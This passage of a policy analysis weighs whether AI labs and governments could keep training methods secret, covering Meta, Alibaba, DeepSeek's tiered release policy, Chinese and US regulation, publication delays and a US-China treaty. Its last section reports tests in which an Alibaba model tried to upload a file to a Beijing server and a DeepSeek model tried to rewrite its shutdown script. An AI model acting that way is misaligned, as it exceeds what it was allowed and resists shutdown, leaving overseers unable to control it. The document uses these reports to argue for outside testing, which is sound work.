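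Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 of Muse Spark with extra safety training. Meta had already launched version 1.3, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would open that version too. Meta still gives away capable models, but it no longer behaves like a publishing lab. Outsiders can read Muse Spark Open's architecture from the weights, and Meta has released code that runs the model faster, but neither the weights nor the code shows how Meta trained it.

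Alibaba has changed course several times. It kept Qwen3-Max closed, and earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful Qwen3.6 model only through its own service. In August it announced that it would release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Then in November it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as its predecessor's.

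Alibaba's staff seem to have disagreed about releasing weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese media reports of a dispute in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release all the weights and managers who cared more about revenue from paid access.

Closing the flagship has not hidden its general design. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) gives 26 August as the planned release date for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, almost three months before Qwen4-Max. On 4 December, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported that Alibaba had released a small model with its latest architecture. A developer that wants to copy the design can start from these models, but it can't get from them whatever Alibaba learned about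 training the large one. Keeping the flagship closed therefore mainly protects data, rewards and experience with very large training runs.

### What labs gain by publishing

Researchers build their reputations on work that other people can read and reproduce, so a lab that lets them publish can hire them more easily. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this reason for publishing. A detailed report also makes a little-known company's test scores more believable.

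Publishing can win customers too. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its policy after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Li added that Americans would not accept paid access to a Chinese company's model, so Zhipu had to be open to reach them.

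Other companies publish because they sell something other than models. Nvidia earns money when people train and run models on its chips, whoever designed the models. Alibaba can attract customers to its cloud service with free Qwen models, although the same business gives it a reason to keep the best one for itself. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve many users while also training new models. If they release the weights, other companies can serve the models.

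The Chinese government encourages this. President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a speech in July 2026. Cheung and Wang argue that open models help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to the models. They also argue that open models let developers around the world improve Chinese software while China is short of computing power. Liang reportedly told investors in May that China had 5 percent of America's computing power.

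Most of these benefits come from releasing weights, though. A customer can run Qwen on their own computers without knowing its learning rate, and a government that wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese technology doesn't need the learning rate published either. Recruitment and scientific prestige are the main benefits that require a technical report. Publishing labs would therefore lose less by agreeing to withhold their methods than by withholding their models, and Meta has already shown that a company can release models while keeping its methods secret.

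Even so, restraint is unstable, because the remaining publishers gain more as others stop. If seven of the eight companies stopped publishing, the eighth would get most of the attention, and ambitious researchers who wanted to publish would have one obvious place to work. Zhipu's change of policy shows how a rival's success with openness can lead a company to abandon a closed strategy. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had also pursued closed models before it began releasing the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

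When a lab breaks a promise not to publish, the other labs find out only after the method is public. Everyone can see the breach, which should make the promise easier to enforce than a promise not to spy. But the other labs can punish the publisher only by excluding it from future cooperation or by publishing their own methods, and publishing more methods would add to the damage.

### The letter in favour of open weights

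On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to pay for shared datasets and tools. They conceded that nobody can recall weights after their release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

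The letter is about weights and doesn't commit anyone to disclosing how they were trained, so OpenAI and Google could sign it while revealing little about their flagship models. It is good evidence that American industry would fight a ban on open models, but much weaker evidence that it would fight an agreement to keep training methods secret, which several signatories already do.

The letter also defends distillation as a widely used technique. That makes sense for companies that train on each other's outputs, but it means that even a successful agreement to stop publishing methods would let developers use distillation to acquire a leader's abilities.

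### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, the publisher that people most often cite against secrecy, has accepted that it might withhold some of its own models. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

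The lowest tier, L1, covers models weaker than the best open-weight model in the area concerned, and DeepSeek may release their weights under its ordinary procedures. L2 covers models that match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the leading closed models. Before releasing an L2 model, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to a set of red lines, reduce the risks, test it without the safety filters of its online service and get approval from an ethics committee. L3 covers models that equal the leading closed models, and DeepSeek may release their weights only if the analysis shows a documented safety margin.

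The tiers do not determine whether DeepSeek publishes its methods. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site Zhidx, explains that they apply to weights and to DeepSeek's online service. DeepSeek promises a model card with every release but a technical report only where appropriate. It also lists these documents among its safety measures, since outsiders can use them to examine a model. DeepSeek therefore treats a report as a way to reduce risk, whereas closed labs worry that a report could help someone build another dangerous model.

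The policy would therefore let DeepSeek keep an L3 model's weights private, sell access online and still publish the training recipe. It would also let DeepSeek decide that a report was inappropriate and publish nothing. So the policy doesn't prove whether DeepSeek will defeat other labs' secrecy or keep its own methods secret too.

Because DeepSeek's rules compare its models with open ones, a rival's release can loosen them. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open one, which puts it in L2. The model stays there until a rival such as Moonshot releases a stronger one, and then it drops to L1 and needs no special approval. If publishing labs adopted similar rules for methods, one lab's restraint would make the next lab's more likely, but a single publication could also lead to a series of others.

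DeepSeek decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. The committee has at least seven members, from management and several of the company's teams, and may invite outside experts. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubts that AI companies will always keep such promises when those promises conflict with commercial interests.

### What Beijing might do

Seven of the eight publishers in the fast group are Chinese. If the order to stop came from Beijing, negotiators would need to persuade one government instead of seven companies. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop them from releasing weights. It should also be able to stop them from publishing technical reports.

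In the summer of 2026 the Chinese government was at least considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open. The Ministry of Commerce discussed the limits with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). One person familiar with the talks said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The scope of the limits was unsettled, and they might apply only to future models.

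Chinese legal scholars had discussed a more detailed scheme in May, at a meeting convened by a court within the Supreme People's Court. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers would only have to register basic open-source technology with the government. Advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not release technology central to national security. Because these categories cover "technology", they could include training methods, unlike DeepSeek's tiers.

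The ministry's October proposal, which is not yet law, would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models and some other technologies internationally, but it appears to make little difference to publishers. Brand and Lambert report that open-source technologies would receive approval automatically, and they think people overreacted. Some specialists they trust believe the proposal is meant to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese start-ups. But once an approval system exists, officials can make it stricter by ending automatic approval.

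Webster thinks Beijing will restrict open releases only when it sees risks that developers can't reduce and that outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model or a demonstration that a model had helped design a pathogen might be enough. Chinese officials can wait, because American labs are usually ahead and will probably encounter new dangers first. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China may come to share the American view that some models are too dangerous to release.

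An official ban on sharing methods with foreigners might not stop them from spreading within China. Companies could still exchange them at conferences or through staff who change jobs, and a method might eventually leak. But the ban would remove the main way the rest of the world learns about these methods.

### What Washington can restrict

The American government has more influence over closed labs than over publishers. Its main rules on exporting sensitive civilian technology do not cover information already freely available to the public, or most research that scientists intend to publish. So the government can restrict exports of a method while a lab keeps it secret, but not after someone publishes it.

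The US government has treated weights similarly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. In October 2026 the government barred DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement. This may reduce the company's sales, but it doesn't stop Americans from reading its reports.

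Congress could try to restrict publication itself, but the First Amendment would be an obstacle. American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid a publication in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though it allowed some regulation. A plain-English description of a training method would probably have at least as much protection.

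In March 1979, the US government persuaded a judge to forbid a magazine, *The Progressive*, to print an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. That September, a Wisconsin newspaper that the order did not cover printed a letter containing similar information. This made the order pointless, and the government dropped the case. A government would have a weaker case for blocking a paper about AI training, since most training methods also have harmless uses.

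It could more easily get companies to agree, for example by making secrecy a condition of government contracts. Companies that reach an agreement by themselves face a different legal risk, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 challenges American labs over their public statements in favour of slowing AI development, and a written pact not to publish would be much easier to challenge than such statements. A lab that decides alone to keep its methods secret faces little antitrust risk, but uncoordinated secrecy of this kind is futile according to conclusion B.

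### Will publication shrink anyway?

In 2022, a researcher who had studied how models like GPT-3 spread forecast a 70 percent chance that the three leading developers would publish less in future years. He also expected developers just behind them to keep releasing similar models in reaction for at least five years. After that, he thought this source of knowledge would more likely than not shrink substantially, either because the leaders would get too far ahead for anyone to copy them or because those behind would decide that publication had become too dangerous.

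The first forecast was right. The second has been right for four years, although Chinese companies have taken over from the mostly Western groups he studied. The third can't be scored before late 2027, but the changes at Meta and Alibaba are some evidence for it.

His two reasons don't explain these changes well. The leaders have not pulled far ahead, since the best open-weight models are only months behind. Danger explains DeepSeek's new policy, but that policy covers weights rather than training methods. Webster thinks Alibaba's earlier closure was most likely commercial, because a large cloud company can earn more by selling access to its best model. Commercial closure is easier to reverse than closure for safety, as Alibaba showed by opening its next flagship. It would be risky to plan on all eight companies losing interest in publishing by 2028.

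### Agreements that leave someone out

If all the fast developers agreed to stop publishing and one slow developer refused, the effect on secrecy would depend on how often the slow one found what the others concealed. Ai2 is fairly safe to leave out of such an agreement today because it works with much smaller budgets. Xiaomi would have looked safe to leave out a few years ago, so a coalition would have to review its membership regularly. A newcomer could also gain a lot of prestige by publishing what the members would not.

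Members could also cheat by helping a university write a paper about their method, or by letting a departing employee take the method to an outsider. The other members would notice the paper but might be unable to prove where the idea came from, since an outsider could have found it independently. This kind of cheating is much harder to police than publishing a technical report under the company's own name.

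Labs might accept a delay more readily than a ban. Suppose the fastest publisher finds a method after four months and publishes it at once. If it waits six months before publishing, and no other publisher gets there sooner, the method stays secret for ten months. The lab can still prove that it had the idea first by adding a random number to the complete paper and posting a hash of the result, so that nobody can guess the contents. Eventually the lab would get recognition and other scientists would get the method. The physicists who reviewed fission papers in 1940 offered authors much the same bargain.

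The main drawback of a six-month delay is that a report attracts the most attention when the model is new. Labs would be tempted to publish early with a big launch, though everyone would notice if they did. A lab could also claim that it discovered a method months earlier than it did, so the agreement should count the six months from the day the lab posts the hash. To keep an architecture secret, the lab would have to hold back the weights too, because anyone could examine them once they were released.

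The labs could instead keep only some kinds of method secret, as they already do with training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek a score of zero for how much it discloses about acquiring its data. If all eight companies promised to withhold data filters, reward models and training tasks, most would hardly have to change what they do. Xiaomi would have to change more, as would Nvidia, which publishes most of its data. These methods also leave little trace in the weights, so an agreement to withhold them could work even if every company kept releasing its models.

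Choosing which methods to publish by how dangerous they are would be better for safety but harder. For Qwen4-Max, for example, Alibaba kept training data that teaches the model to find and repair software flaws, and removed data meant to improve its skill at attacks. A lab could publish the first kind of data and withhold the second. But most methods have no such specialised purpose. A better optimiser helps a model learn about vaccines and viruses equally well, so a lab that wanted to publish it could always call it harmless. Other labs would learn of a bad decision only by reading the paper.

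A six-month delay in publishing methods that weights don't reveal seems the most promising of these arrangements, because publishers would give up the least and any company can try it without waiting for the others. But if even one fast publisher finds a method and refuses to wait, the delay still achieves little for that method.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

A deal between the two governments could cover all the companies in the table. If Congress authorised it, the deal would also avoid the antitrust problem in the United States, but not the constitutional one. Companies in other countries could still publish. Mistral in France and SK Telecom in South Korea both train large models, and either might become the world's most prominent publisher if American and Chinese companies stopped publishing.

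The governments themselves could cheat without publishing anything. China could order its labs to share methods with one another and truthfully tell the United States that it was keeping those methods from the public. An agreement on publication would not forbid this. The agreement would need more intrusive checks if it were meant to slow the race between the two countries than if it were meant only to keep methods from criminals and smaller states.

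China would probably also want something in return. Open research partly makes up for China's shortage of chips, because Chinese labs benefit from other people's improvements to their designs. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls, but many people in Washington would consider that more dangerous than publishing a technical report.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much stricter agreement in November 2025. Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban could cover more efficient training methods on both grounds, because they allow a smaller and less conspicuous cluster to produce the same model. If so, researchers could not work on these methods at all, whether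 or not they meant to publish the results.

Governments can verify the first part of such a treaty by counting chips and inspecting data centres. Enforcing the second part would depend heavily on interviews and on colleagues willing to report violations, because a few people with an idea and a small computer are much harder to find than a data centre. Plan A, which proposes monitoring large clusters while developers publish their methods, avoids this difficulty. But each published improvement in efficiency makes the monitoring harder, which is the main argument for including at least some limits on research.

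### The case against agreeing to secrecy

Outsiders have found problems in open models that their developers might have missed or kept quiet. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. A month later, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the company's safety filters and 12 percent with them.

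These tests required access to the models, so they would still be possible under an agreement limited to training methods. Finding out why the DeepSeek model resisted shutdown would be harder. Researchers would need to know what its training had rewarded, which is hard to determine when a lab conceals its reward models, even if it releases the weights. Labs could show the details to selected researchers in confidence, but those researchers would depend on the labs' goodwill, and nobody else could check their work.

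Secrecy could also hold back methods that make AI safer. An agreement might exempt safety research, but it is often hard to distinguish from other AI research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make AI systems do what people want, and later helped make chatbots commercially successful. Depending on how strict it was, a committee reviewing such a method in 2017 or today might keep it secret because it made models more useful or approve it because it made them safer.

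The most serious objection is that an agreement would protect the power and lead of the companies best placed to organise secrecy, which also profit from it, in the name of public safety. The signatories of the July letter warned that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". An example came the month before, when the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its most advanced models. The company had to disable them for everybody because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

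Supporters of secrecy can answer that people who have downloaded an open model can keep using it even if its maker's methods stay secret. This answer works well for a hospital or a small company that needs a working model next year, but less well over a decade, because the model becomes outdated and only those who know the methods can build its successor. Making methods public after six or twelve months would help, since newcomers would start somewhat behind the leaders but would still have a way to compete. If secrecy were permanent, newcomers would have to rediscover everything themselves, and the leaders would have little reason to agree to end it.
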